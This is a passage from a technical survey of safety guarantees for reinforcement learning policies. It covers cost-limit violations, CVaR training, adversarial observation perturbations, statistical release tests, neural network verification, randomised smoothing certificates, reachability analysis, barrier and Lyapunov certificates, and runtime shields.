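Policies trained under cost limits can still exceed them. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) evaluated PPO-Lagrangian for 1,200 episodes on a task where a simulated car must reach a goal. The cost exceeded the limit in 20.8 percent of episodes, and in most of those (13.2 percent of all episodes) it was more than four times the limit. The paper's method, which adds warnings from a model that interprets images, made no detectable difference on this task.

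*Saute RL* (2022) reports the distribution of costs for several methods on a similar driving task, using episodes from training.

| Method | Average | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR (worst 1 percent) | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

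The PID version of the Lagrangian method has a lower average cost than CPO or the plain version, but its worst episodes have higher costs. Sauté does best because it adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. Even so, its average cost of 0.22 comes from at most 1 percent of episodes, so the costs of those episodes must average at least 22. In the CRAX comparison, a version of Sauté was the least safe of the constrained methods. Its results depended on how strongly the agent discounted its future budget. With one setting, the agent ignored the limit. With another, it kept to the limit but earned almost no reward on two of the three tasks tried.

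If the cost limit is zero, a policy that meets it on average must also meet it in every episode, because costs can't be negative. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tests methods with this limit and reports the probability of a safe episode. But in Lagrangian methods, the measured cost can never be below a limit of zero, so the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall, and the agent may become too cautious to do its task.

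### Training on the worst episodes

CVaR training puts the limit on the most expensive episodes. It commonly uses the formula

CVaR = min over q of { q + E[max(C − q, 0)] / α },

where C is the cost of an episode and α is the share of episodes to average over. The minimum is at the cost that only the worst α share exceeds. In the example, α is 5 percent and q is 0, which gives 25/0.05 = 500. Training adjusts q along with the policy and puts a price on the whole expression instead of on the average cost.

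A CVaR limit of 25 is much stricter than an average limit of 25. If high-cost episodes each have a cost of 500 and the rest have a cost of zero, the CVaR limit allows at most 0.25 percent of episodes to be high-cost, while the average limit allows up to 5 percent.

An agent trained to limit its tail cost learns about the tail only from the episodes in it. A batch of 30 episodes contains one or two from the worst 5 percent, and the formula for conditional value at risk (CVaR) multiplies their excess cost by 20. If the tail is the worst 1 percent, most batches contain no tail episodes and the multiplier is 100. Collecting 100 tail episodes for a single estimate takes about 2,000 episodes at 5 percent and 10,000 at 1 percent. The problem gets worse as the policy improves. Once high-cost episodes fall to 0.25 percent, a batch of 30 has only a 7 percent chance of including one, so the penalty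 on cost usually falls just when the policy has become safe.

### Small errors in the observations

All of these costs come from episodes with accurate observations. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022), Zuxin Liu and colleagues found that constrained policies that had been safe broke their limits when their observations were slightly altered. One of their attacks chose the alterations that raised cost most, and another chose those that raised the agent's reward.

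An attack that raises reward can cause violations because a good constrained policy operates close to its limit. In Point Circle, for example, the agent would earn the most by circling outside a boundary it must stay within, so a successful policy keeps the agent just inside it. If the position sensor reads slightly too far inward, the agent moves outward, crosses the boundary and earns more. An operator would notice the attacks on simulated robots in earlier sections because they lowered the return, but this attack would raise it, so only a separate measurement of cost would reveal the attack.

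### Testing before release

High-confidence methods address these failures by testing the finished policy instead of relying on training. Philip Thomas and colleagues describe one family, Seldonian algorithms, in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019). A Seldonian algorithm splits its data in two and uses the first part to choose a candidate policy. It then runs a statistical test on the second part and returns the policy only if the test shows, at a chosen level of confidence, that the policy meets the requirement. Otherwise it returns no policy. A shield, by contrast, overrides unsafe actions while the policy is running.

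For a limit on average cost, a simple test uses Hoeffding's inequality. If an episode can cost anything from 0 to B, then with 95 percent confidence the true average over n independent episodes is at most

measured average + B √(ln 20 / 2n).

With B = 1,000 and n = 3,000, the added margin is 22.3, so a policy passes the test for a limit of 25 only if its measured average cost is below 2.7. With the 128 episodes Tomilin and colleagues used to evaluate each policy, the margin is 108, so even a policy with no recorded cost would fail. Tests that use the measured variance can be less demanding, but benchmark averages don't guarantee that a policy will keep to its limit.

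Counting violations is easier. If a policy violates its limit in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of seeing no violations in 3,000 independent episodes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. Seeing none therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the violation rate is at most about 0.1 percent. A single violation would raise the bound to about 0.16 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million episodes without a violation.

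The developer must choose the final policy before the test and test it on fresh episodes. Suppose someone tests 20 policies, each with a true violation rate of 0.1 percent, and releases one that passes. Each has a 5 percent chance of showing no violations, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The result applies only to the network tested. A network retrained with a new seed needs its own test, because costs vary so much between seeds.

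Running thousands of episodes with an untested policy may itself be dangerous, so safe policy improvement uses data recorded under an existing policy and accepts a new one only if it is, with high confidence, at least as good as the old one. One way to estimate the new policy's performance is to weight each recorded episode by how much more likely it would be under the new policy than under the old one. These weights can become extreme. If the new policy is 10 percent more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the episode's weight is about 13,800, and a few such episodes can dominate the estimate. Other methods keep the old policy's behaviour wherever data are scarce, which limits both the risk and the possible improvement.

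The bound of 0.1 percent holds only for the conditions that produced the test episodes. If the developer ran those episodes in a simulator, it bounds the violation rate only in that simulator. The rate can be much higher if dangerous episodes are more common when the policy is deployed than they were in the test, and an attacker who controls the observations can create episodes that never occurred in the test.

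## What can be certified when a policy's inputs are perturbed?

A verifier tries to prove that no observation in a given region leads the policy to an unsafe action, whereas testing covers only sampled episodes. If the proof succeeds, no attack within that region can make the policy act unsafely. The uncertified defences against false observations had no such guarantee, and later attacks broke several of them.

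For small networks, researchers can prove guarantees against perturbed inputs one decision at a time. For larger networks, they add random noise to the policy's observations, which allows statistical guarantees, including some on total reward. The guarantees usually cover only small perturbations, and the added noise often lowers the policy's reward under normal conditions.

### Proving that one decision is safe

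*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the verification problem in terms of the policy network, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. In its example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. X contains every sensor reading within a small distance of the true one, and Y contains every output that would make the robot drive forward. The decision is safe if no input in X produces an output in Y.

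An exact solver translates the network and the unsafe outputs into a system of constraints, then searches for an input that satisfies all of them. If it finds one, the developer gets a specific sensor reading on which the policy fails. If it proves that none exists, the decision is safe.

Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer to compute a set containing every output the network can produce from the input set X. This set is usually larger than the true set of outputs. If it doesn't overlap the set of unsafe outputs Y, the decision is safe for every input in X. If it lies entirely inside Y, every input in X is unsafe. If it only partly overlaps Y, the method can't determine whether the decision is safe, because the network may never produce the outputs in the overlap. The survey's formal definition counts a violation only when the computed set lies entirely inside Y, which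 is too strict because a single unsafe input is enough.

A tiny network shows how the method works. Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −0.1 and 0.1,

and suppose that any y above 0.15 is unsafe.

1. Interval bounds treat the two terms separately. Each lies between 0 and 0.1, so y lies between 0 and 0.2. This range overlaps the unsafe region, so it proves nothing.
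2. The verifier splits the inputs at zero. When x is negative, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 0.1. When x is positive, the reverse is true.
3. On both halves, y therefore lies between 0 and 0.1, which is its true range, and the decision is safe.

The interval bounds were too wide because they allowed both terms to equal 0.1 at once, which no single x can do. Linear relaxation, a tighter kind of bound propagation, avoids this by bounding each term by a linear function of x. On this interval, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 0.1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (0.1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two, x cancels and leaves an upper bound of 0.1 without splitting. The terms rarely cancel completely in larger networks, so tools such as α,β-CROWN combine linear relaxation with splitting.

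### The cost of an exact answer

Once a solver has fixed which ReLU terms are zero, the rest of the network is linear and easy to check. But 50 terms that could each be zero or positive give up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Splitting the inputs also takes a lot of computation, because halving the range of each of the 17 numbers in a HalfCheetah observation gives 131,072 regions.

Guy Katz and others proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. A ReLU's output is either zero or positive, and these two states can represent "false" and "true" in a logical formula, so a method that quickly verified every network would also quickly solve every such formula. This result concerns the hardest cases, and verifiers often finish quickly on individual networks.

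The survey compares tools on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and on several small control policies. Many tools took similar amounts of time on ACAS Xu. On the control policies, bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew.

Some tools map all the inputs on which a policy acts unsafely. The table shows the share of these inputs that each tool found and how many seconds it took. VCAS is another aircraft collision-avoidance task. In Dubin's rejoin, one aircraft joins another in formation.

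| Task | Exact method | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 100% in 6,352 | 90.8% in 12.8 | 90.5% in 0.65 | 90.5% in 0.3 |
| CartPole | – | 75.5% in 32 | 76.5% in 2 | 76.8% in 4.5 |
| LunarLander | – | 75.1% in 85 | 76.5% in 12 | 75.6% in 59 |
| Dubin's rejoin | – | 78.7% in 656 | 85.0% in 260 | 90.1% in 66 |

On VCAS, the exact method took an hour and 46 minutes. PREMAP took under 13 seconds but missed about 9 percent of the unsafe inputs. The two ProVe methods, which use sampling, were usually even faster, with errors of up to 0.5 percent. On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, every tool missed almost a quarter of the unsafe inputs. Maps of unsafe inputs can show a developer where to retrain a policy, but they don't certify the inputs outside them.

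All these policies are simple networks that choose from a short list of actions. Transformers are harder to verify because their attention layers are not piecewise linear, and policies with memory are harder because their actions also depend on earlier observations. Memory was part of the best ATLA defence against false observations, so the most robust policies may also be the hardest to certify.

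### Voting over noisy observations

At each decision, randomised smoothing makes many copies of the observation, adds random noise to each, and takes the action that the network chooses most often. A small change to the observation barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't much change how often the network chooses each action. The method doesn't require any analysis of the network's internal calculations.

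Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the two most popular actions receive shares p₁ and p₂ of the vote. The winner stays the same for any change to the observation smaller than

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r is the certified radius. The size of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input. With vote shares of 90 and 10 percent, r is 1.28σ. Because the program estimates the vote shares from samples, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

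In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to Q-learning by averaging the network's estimated value for each action, instead of counting votes, and rescaling the averages to lie between 0 and 1. This can greatly reduce the radius. If values range from 0 to 20 and the best two actions average 10 and 9, the rescaled values are 0.50 and 0.45, and r is only 0.06σ. The radius would be this small even if noise never changed which action had the highest estimated value.

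The largest radii came from Freeway, a video game about crossing a busy road. A policy trained with RadialRL, which penalises the worst loss under small perturbations, had a certified radius of about 1.6 at σ = 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an 84 by 84 pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, changes each pixel by 0.019, or about five of 255 brightness steps.

In Pong, most policies could tolerate noise of only about σ = 0.01 to 0.03. Even with a 90 percent vote, σ = 0.03 would give a certified radius of 0.038, or about a tenth of one brightness step per pixel.

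### From single decisions to total reward

Certifying every decision in a run would also certify its reward, but this reasoning fails if even one decision is uncertified. *CROP* instead searches the possible runs. In each state, it finds every action an attack of size ε could cause, follows each one, and reports the lowest return on any branch. For the RadialRL policy on Freeway, the certified return over 200 steps was 2 at ε = 1.2 and σ = 0.75. For comparison, another policy had a certified return of 3 under a negligible attack of ε = 0.001.

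Wu and colleagues also attacked the policies, using the network's gradients to choose the changes to the inputs. Over a wide range of attack sizes, the return under attack equalled the certified return, so the bound could not have been higher. In a highway driving task, some policies did noticeably better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, so either the attacks were weak or the bounds were loose.

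The search took between a few hours and five days, and was limited to 10 steps on CartPole and the driving task. It requires an environment without randomness and certifies only one starting state.

The confidence level is another weakness. Each decision's certificate holds with 95 percent confidence, and Wu and colleagues multiply these confidence levels together for all the states an attacker could affect. With 20 such states, the confidence for the whole run is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. They expect few such states in practice, but their threat model lets the attacker change every observation. Setting a stricter confidence level for each decision would solve the problem, but it would shrink the radii or require more samples.

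Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly. Their policy acts on one noisy copy of each observation. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, measured as the ℓ2 norm of all its changes together, and may spend it on the most important moments. If the policy achieves some result, such as winning a round, with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

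Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 95 percent, the guarantee is 74 percent when B equals σ, 36 percent at 2σ and 9 percent at 3σ.

The standard proof for image classifiers does not cover an attacker who adapts during an episode. The policy's actions can reveal what noise it received earlier, and the attacker can use this to choose later changes. Kumar and colleagues proved that in the worst case over all possible tasks, such an attacker uses its whole budget on the first observation. The theorem assumes that the attacker can't predict the noise, so it doesn't cover someone who knows the random number generator's seed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that *CROP*'s bounds based on smoothing whole runs don't hold against adaptive attackers, but they say that *CROP*'s search does not have this limitation.

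Kumar and colleagues estimated each policy's return from 10,000 noisy episodes and certified it with 95 percent confidence. On CartPole and a single round of Pong, the smoothed policy's certified return was higher than what an undefended policy earned under attack. The smoothed policies also did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the bound was loose for these tasks or the attack was weak.

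The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has scored 21 goals. An attacker who spends a budget of σ on each of 21 rounds has a total budget of √21 × σ, or about 4.6σ. If a result has a 95 percent probability without an attack, the certificate guarantees it a probability of at least 74 percent against a budget of σ, but only 0.2 percent against 4.6σ. The bound has to hold even for tasks in which one early mistake ruins everything afterward, whereas each round of Pong is almost unaffected by the rounds before it.

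*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average return with a different calculation. It runs the smoothed policy many times and finds the lowest average return an adversary could produce by making bad runs more likely, within a limit set by the size of the attack. This resembles the reweighting behind CVaR. The paper reports higher certified returns than earlier methods achieved. Its approach also covers attackers who replace a limited number of the policy's actions.

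### Stronger attacks on smoothed policies

Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) found in *Breaking the Barrier* that earlier tests had made smoothed policies look more robust than they were. The usual attack ignored the noise that the policy adds to its observations. Their attack includes this noise when calculating how to change the image. The table shows average scores for their own smoothed policies when each attack could change every pixel by up to 0.05.

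| Game | No attack | Usual attack | Attack that accounts for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

These results do not contradict any certificate, because the attacks that made the policies fail were probably well outside the certified regions. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 0.05 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4.2, more than twice the radius of 1.6 in the Freeway example. But a change of 0.05 is only about 13 brightness steps, so a correct certificate may not cover attacks that are small by ordinary standards.

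Noise also lowers the reward of policies that did not train with it. Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed policies earned much less than unsmoothed ones when not under attack and were hardly more robust. They improved both reward and robustness by training with noise and, for policies based on Q-learning, adding a network that removes much of the noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing cut its policies' success rate without attacks to about 65 percent. The researchers therefore deployed the unsmoothed policy, which the certificate does not cover, and used the certificate only to check that the policy responds smoothly to its inputs.

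### Bounds for risk-averse objectives

The reward certificates above mostly concern averages. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend the method of Mu and colleagues to an objective that gives bad runs extra weight:

U = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)].

R is the total reward, and β is a negative number that represents how much the designer dislikes risk. Suppose a policy earns 1 in 90 percent of runs and 0 in the rest. Its average reward is 0.9, while U is 0.87 at β = −0.6 and 0.45 at β = −5.

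To compute a bound, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' proof that this is the worst case for normally distributed noise supports the assumption. The bound then depends on how much of the probability an attack can shift from good runs to bad ones. If the limit on the attacker is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ1 norm, this share is at most

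2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.

On Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land on a pad, σ was 0.05. The bound then has to allow for 38 percent of runs ending as badly as possible at ε = 0.05, 68 percent at 0.1 and 95 percent at 0.2. The researchers tested ε up to 1, but above about 0.2 the bound has to allow for this outcome in almost every run.

They also trained policies with different values of β and compared the certified bounds. Moderate risk aversion in training generally raised the bounds, even when the test used the plain average. On Lunar Lander, the bounds improved as β fell from −0.3 to −0.7 and then worsened at −0.8.

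In a machine-maintenance task, the best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. Li and colleagues argue that a policy that repairs earlier is more likely to make the same choice when its reading of the wear is slightly wrong. If it repairs much too early, the extra cost outweighs this benefit. Li and colleagues do not report returns under actual attacks, so the gap between the certified bounds and the damage a real attacker could do is unknown.

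### A certified decision can still be wrong

In *Position* (2025), Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certified radius measures the distance to the nearest input that changes the decision, whether or not the decision is correct. They describe a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, which makes it certified everywhere but useless. Similarly, a driving policy that always accelerates is perfectly stable but unsafe.

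This objection applies most strongly to certificates of stable actions. When a verifier proves that a robot will not drive forward into an obstacle, the property being proved defines what counts as a mistake. A reward certificate also accounts for outcomes, so the policy that always accelerates would get a low bound. Both kinds of certificate still depend on the designer choosing the right property or reward.

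Cullen and colleagues also point out that an observation an attacker has already changed can receive a certificate. The certificate is still useful if the attacker's limit is known. Suppose the attacker can change an observation by at most 0.1 and the policy has a certified radius of 0.2 at the observation it receives. The true observation must lie within that radius, so the policy takes the same action as it would have without the attack. Without a known limit, the radius doesn't show whether an attack has occurred. An attacker who sees the radius can even use it to rule out changes that are too small to work.

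Real attackers may not stay within an ℓ2 limit. If a white object 20 pixels tall moves one pixel sideways against a black background, 40 pixels change completely, which is an ℓ2 change of 6.3. A person would hardly notice, but the change is far outside the radius of 1.6 from Freeway. Cullen and colleagues give image rotations and shifts as examples of attacks that such certificates usually do not cover.

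The designer can choose a region that matches the expected errors. A verifier can check any region that the designer can describe with linear constraints, such as every distance reading within five centimetres of the true one. This works well for a few physical measurements, but all the realistic changes to a camera image are much harder to describe this way.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

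A proof about a network usually applies to exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Suppose a network computes y = (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 for x between 1 and 3, and any y below 0.5 is unsafe. In exact arithmetic, y equals x, so the network is provably safe. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000 and returns y = 0, which is unsafe. Real networks seldom contain such extreme numbers, but an attacker can search for inputs on which small rounding errors change a close decision.

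Rounding can also make the verifier's own calculations wrong. For example, rounding a bound of 0.1500001 down to 0.15 could make a failed proof appear to succeed. Sound verifiers prevent this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. To cover rounding in the deployed network as well, the verifier must widen its bounds to include the largest possible rounding error of each operation. In the earlier ReLU example, y is at most 0.1 and the limit is 0.15, so the proof holds if rounding changes y by less than 0.05. The proof holds only for the number format and order of operations that the verifier assumed, so moving the network to a different chip may require a new check.

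Randomised smoothing is less sensitive to rounding inside the network, because its theorem holds for any function, including the rounded one. However, the theorem assumes exactly normal noise, which computers only approximate.

Verifiers are also complex programs that can contain bugs even when the theorem they implement is correct. The pseudocode in Li and colleagues' paper applies the exponential at every time step, while their theorem applies it once to the total reward. This may be a misprint, but a program that followed the pseudocode would certify the wrong quantity.

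Checking a solver's answer is often easier than producing it. If the solver reports an unsafe input, a developer can run the network on that input. If it reports that there is none, it can output a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. In the ReLU example, the proof would have two cases: y equals x when x is at least 0, and −x when x is at most 0, and y is at most 0.1 in both. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that neither allows y to exceed 0.15, using exact fractions to avoid rounding. A bug in the solver then can't produce a false certificate unless the checker also fails. For a large network, the proof may contain millions of cases, so storing and checking it can take a long time.

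## What can be certified about a policy's behaviour over time?

The verifiers described so far mostly check one decision at a time. A robot makes thousands of decisions in a run, and each one affects what it observes next. A guarantee about the whole run therefore has to cover the closed loop, meaning the policy and its environment together.

### Why safe steps do not add up

Suppose each of a robot's decisions is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that a run of 1,000 decisions is entirely safe is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To raise that to 0.99, the robot could make an unsafe decision only about once in 100,000. If failures are not independent, the probability of a safe run can't be calculated from the per-decision probability alone. It could be 0.999 if one run in 1,000 consists entirely of unsafe decisions and the rest are safe, or zero if every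 run contains exactly one unsafe decision.

Even certainty that each step is safe may not guarantee that a policy stays safe over time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by at most 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. When it is 30 metres from a wall, every action passes a check that the car won't hit the wall in the next tenth of a second, but no sequence of actions avoids the crash. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can also be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors build up.

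### Following every reachable state

Closed-loop reachability starts with a set of possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for every step computed.

Bound propagation usually makes each set too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Suppose a policy reads a robot's position x and moves the robot by −0.5x, halving its distance from zero at every step. If the program bounds the position and the movement separately, a start between −1 and 1 gives a movement between −0.5 and 0.5, and a next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range is about −58 to 58, although the robot is within 0.001 of zero.

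Linear relaxation removes this error by tracking how the movement depends on the position. The shape of the sets can cause another error. Suppose a system turns its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, and the program stores each set as an upright box. A turned square needs a box √2 times as wide, so after ten steps the box is 32 times too wide. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) describes this wrapping effect and reduces it by fitting the shape of the sets to the closed loop. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) mentions another option, bounding many steps of the loop in one calculation. This gives tighter bounds than many short calculations but takes more computing time.

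Formal methods can become more conservative over longer horizons, even with tiny networks. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) tested a policy with two layers of five neurons that controlled a linear system with two state variables. One formal method gave accurate reachable sets over five steps, but the formal methods became increasingly conservative over nine steps. Sampling trajectories avoids this growing conservatism but can miss a trajectory that fails.

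The reachable set itself sometimes grows. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, bound the distance between two trajectories after T steps by e^(σT) times their initial distance, where σ is the fastest average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If σ is 0.1, the bound allows a small initial difference to grow 22,000-fold in 100 steps. They estimate σ from points on a grid and could miss a faster rate between those points, so the result is not a proof.

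### Functions that cover every future step

Another approach assigns a number to each state and proves a rule about how that number changes in one step, without computing the reachable states. If the rule holds in every relevant state, it also holds over any number of steps.

A barrier function B proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. For a system that moves in steps, it must satisfy three conditions for some threshold δ:

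- B(x) ≤ δ in every initial state.
- B(x) > δ in every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ δ now, then B(x) ≤ δ after the next step.

The system starts at or below the threshold and can never cross it, so it never reaches an unsafe state. Suppose the turning system starts in a square whose corners are 1.41 from the origin, and every state at least 2 away is unsafe. Box-based reachability cannot prove safety even for the first step, because the corners of the new box are exactly 2 from the origin. But turning does not change the distance from the origin, so that distance is a barrier function with threshold δ = 1.5, which proves that the system is safe forever.

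*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses the continuous-time version of a barrier certificate. This is a function B that must be positive in unsafe states, zero or negative in initial states, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Within some region that the system never leaves, V must also shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

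V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(current state).

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it approaches zero and the system approaches the target. If the turning system also moved 10 percent closer to the origin at each step, the distance would be a Lyapunov function with κ = 0.1. Every starting state in the region leads to the target, so the region lies inside the target's region of attraction.

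When chance affects the system, an absolute guarantee may be impossible, but a nonnegative supermartingale can bound the risk. This is a function V that is never negative and whose expected value after the next step is never above its current value. If V is at most p at the start and at least 1 in every unsafe state, then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p.

1. Stop the system as soon as it reaches an unsafe state, and let it run otherwise.
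2. The expected value of V can't rise, so it stays at or below p.
3. Runs that have reached an unsafe state each contribute at least 1, and the others contribute at least zero. The expected value is therefore at least the probability of having reached an unsafe state.
4. That probability is therefore at most p, however long the system runs.

A robot on a table drifts one centimetre left or right with equal probability until it reaches its dock, where it stays, or falls off the edge, 100 centimetres from the dock. If V is the distance from the dock divided by 100, a robot that starts five centimetres from the dock has at most a 5 percent chance of falling, and here the bound is exact.

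Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) represent such functions as neural networks in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*. Their method bounds the probability that a system reaches its goal while avoiding unsafe states, with no time limit. It can check an existing policy, fine-tune one that fails, or train a new one, and they tested it on three simulated tasks. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to continuous time, and its examples include a randomly disturbed pendulum under a neural controller.

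### How a network learns a certificate

For complex systems, researchers usually train a network to serve as the barrier or Lyapunov function, sometimes together with the policy. Training on sampled states cannot prove that the conditions hold between the samples, so a verifier checks the result. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical cycle of training and verification.

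1. Train the network to satisfy the conditions on sampled states.
2. Search for a counterexample, a state that violates a condition. The search starts from many states and follows the network's gradients toward larger violations.
3. If the search finds none, compute bounds on the conditions over the whole region. Where the bounds are inconclusive, split the region into smaller parts, and bound and search each part again.
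4. Add any counterexamples to the training data and return to the first step.

The cycle ends when the verifier has proved every part safe or runs out of time. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

A counterexample shows a fault in the certificate, but the policy may still be fine. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) saw this in cartpole in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. After a first stage of training that estimated the region of attraction, the sampled trajectories converged in every training run, but a search found counterexamples to every certificate. Training only on counterexamples produced nothing that passed any test. Running the first stage and then training on counterexamples led to a complete proof in all five runs.

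Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate verification step. Their training loss uses bounds over entire sets of states instead of sampled points, so a loss of zero proves all three barrier conditions. The boundary where B equals zero moves whenever the network changes, so the program has to enclose it again at each training step.

In principle, every safe discrete-time system has a certificate, which Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) cite as a standard result in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. If the search for a certificate fails on a safe system, the neural network may be too simple to represent one, training may have missed it, or the verifier may be unable to confirm it.

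### Which systems researchers have verified

The 2025 paper on two-stage training shows how quickly verification gets harder as the number of state variables grows. The table lists the strongest check the paper's controllers passed in five of the simulated systems.

| System | State variables | Strongest check passed | Volume of region | Proof time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Proof of convergence | 58 | 4 seconds |
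| Pendulum, high torque | 2 | Proof of convergence | 2,947 | 4 seconds |
| Cartpole | 4 | Proof of convergence | 306 | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | Proof of staying in a smaller set; no counterexample found in the full region | 6.6 million | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Over a million sampled trajectories converged | 1.2 billion | – |

The volumes combine positions, angles and speeds, so they cannot be compared between systems. The cartpole region covers less than 1 percent of the box of states used in training. For the 12-variable quadrotor, longer searches often found counterexamples to the certificate, even though all the sampled trajectories converged.

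The newer verifier improves on dReal, an older solver that took almost 11 hours to verify the Van der Pol system and returned no result on cartpole. But going from two to four variables still increased the newer verifier's time about 20,000-fold.

These controllers were also easier to certify than ordinary policies because they were trained together with their certificates. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that existing deep policies often fail to reach their goals safely with high probability. Developers then have to retrain and recertify them repeatedly, with little guidance on what to improve. Marzari and colleagues add that the field has no standard benchmarks for verification over many steps, so methods are hard to compare.

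Alavi and colleagues certified much larger systems, including a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Their method relies on monotonicity, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. In a monotone traffic model, for example, more cars now can't mean fewer cars later. The method also requires that any state above an unsafe state is itself unsafe. The highest corner of a box of states is therefore the worst case for the whole box, and the verifier doesn't have to search inside it. A walking robot is not monotone. Any system can become part of a larger monotone one, but the result may be harder to certify.

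### Shields and wrappers

A developer can also leave the learned policy unverified and override it when necessary. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) reviews several ways to do this. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches to a certified backup controller when it predicts that the system will become unsafe. A shield rejects or replaces actions that would violate a formal safety specification. A predictive safety filter uses a model to adjust the proposed action to keep the system within its limits.

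In the car example, a shield could let the policy drive freely until the distance to the wall was about to fall below the stopping distance, and then brake. The safety proof covers the brakes, the distance sensor and the timing of the switch. It would hold even if the learned policy chose actions at random. The certificate therefore applies to the combined system and is no evidence that the policy would be safe on its own.

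The shield also needs a safe action available whenever it intervenes. A control barrier function is a barrier function for which such an action exists in every state of the safe set. If the action affects the system linearly, a verifier needs to check only the most extreme actions. The guarantee is weaker when the monitor is a learned network. In Recovery RL, for example, a network estimates the chance of a future violation, and a recovery policy takes over when the estimate is too high, so an underestimate would let a dangerous action through.

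Malaniya and colleagues' method, CALF-Wrapper, is designed to ensure that a system eventually reaches a goal region and stays there. It needs a fallback controller that already does this, perhaps inefficiently, and a trained policy with its critic, the network that estimates future return.

1. Record the critic's estimate for the starting state as a benchmark.
2. At each step outside the goal region, compare the critic's current estimate with the benchmark. If it is higher by at least a fixed amount ν, use the trained policy and raise the benchmark to the new estimate.
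3. Otherwise, use the trained policy with a probability that shrinks over time, and use the fallback the rest of the time.
4. Inside the goal region, always use the fallback.

The critic's estimate has an upper limit, so the benchmark can rise only finitely many times. The probabilities in step 3 have a finite sum, so the system also eventually stops choosing the trained policy at random. From then on, only the fallback acts. The combined system therefore reaches the goal with at least the probability that the fallback guarantees from every starting state.

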